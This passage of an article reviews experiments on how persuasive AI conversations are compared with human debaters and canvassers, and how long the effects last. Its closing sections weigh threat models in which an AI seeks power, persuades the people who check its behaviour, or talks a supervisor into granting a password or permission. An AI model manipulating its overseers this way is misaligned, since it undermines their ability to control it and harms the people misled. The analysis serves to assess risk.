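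In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI had a much larger effect. The debaters typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 for the limited version. Across groups and conditions, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the shift.

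This suggests that the AI won by saying more, and that its individual arguments were no better than a champion debater's. In Bostrom's terms, it had an advantage in speed rather than quality. The difference may not matter to someone trying to resist persuasion. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner made inaccurate claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

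### Donations and lasting effects

People may agree with an argument without acting on it, so the fourth experiment involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they discussed donating with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or they talked to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

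Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, which for the first three experiments was usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of talking to a person from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

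Small lasting effects could add up if people talked to the same AI every day, but the experiments did not test this. They also used paid volunteers willing to spend 14 minutes talking to a stranger. People might respond differently to a friend or a doctor they trust, and a human persuader might do better face to face. The participants risked at most £1, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into giving up their savings.

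### From winning an argument to holding power

Persuasion affects an election only through the people it reaches. Suppose an AI can change the votes of 5 percent of the people who talk to it at length. It will change one vote in 1,000 if 2 percent of voters have such a conversation, and 25 in 1,000 if half do. A change of one in 1,000 could decide only a very close election. In this example, finding an audience matters more than becoming more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. Platforms can limit an AI's reach by requiring users to prove that they are human.

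An AI that wanted to govern would need lasting support, so the decline over ten months would be a serious obstacle. It would have to keep persuading people while opponents, perhaps with AI systems of their own, argued against it. It would also need officials to keep obeying after their initial enthusiasm faded.

An AI's argument has to work for only a few minutes if the AI is making a single request, such as for a password or a supervisor's permission to run a program. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with goals of its own could influence the people whose job is to check its behaviour. Those people would have reasons to be suspicious that the participants in these experiments didn't have. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems have no property or votes but speak very movingly about their own suffering. In that world, the AI systems are held back mainly because people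 widely understand what the systems want to do with power.

The people who control persuasive AI may be the first to gain power from it. A rich campaign could replace its human canvassers with AI and reach many more voters. Even if every campaign used the same AI, the company that supplied it could influence the result by deciding which positions it would argue for.
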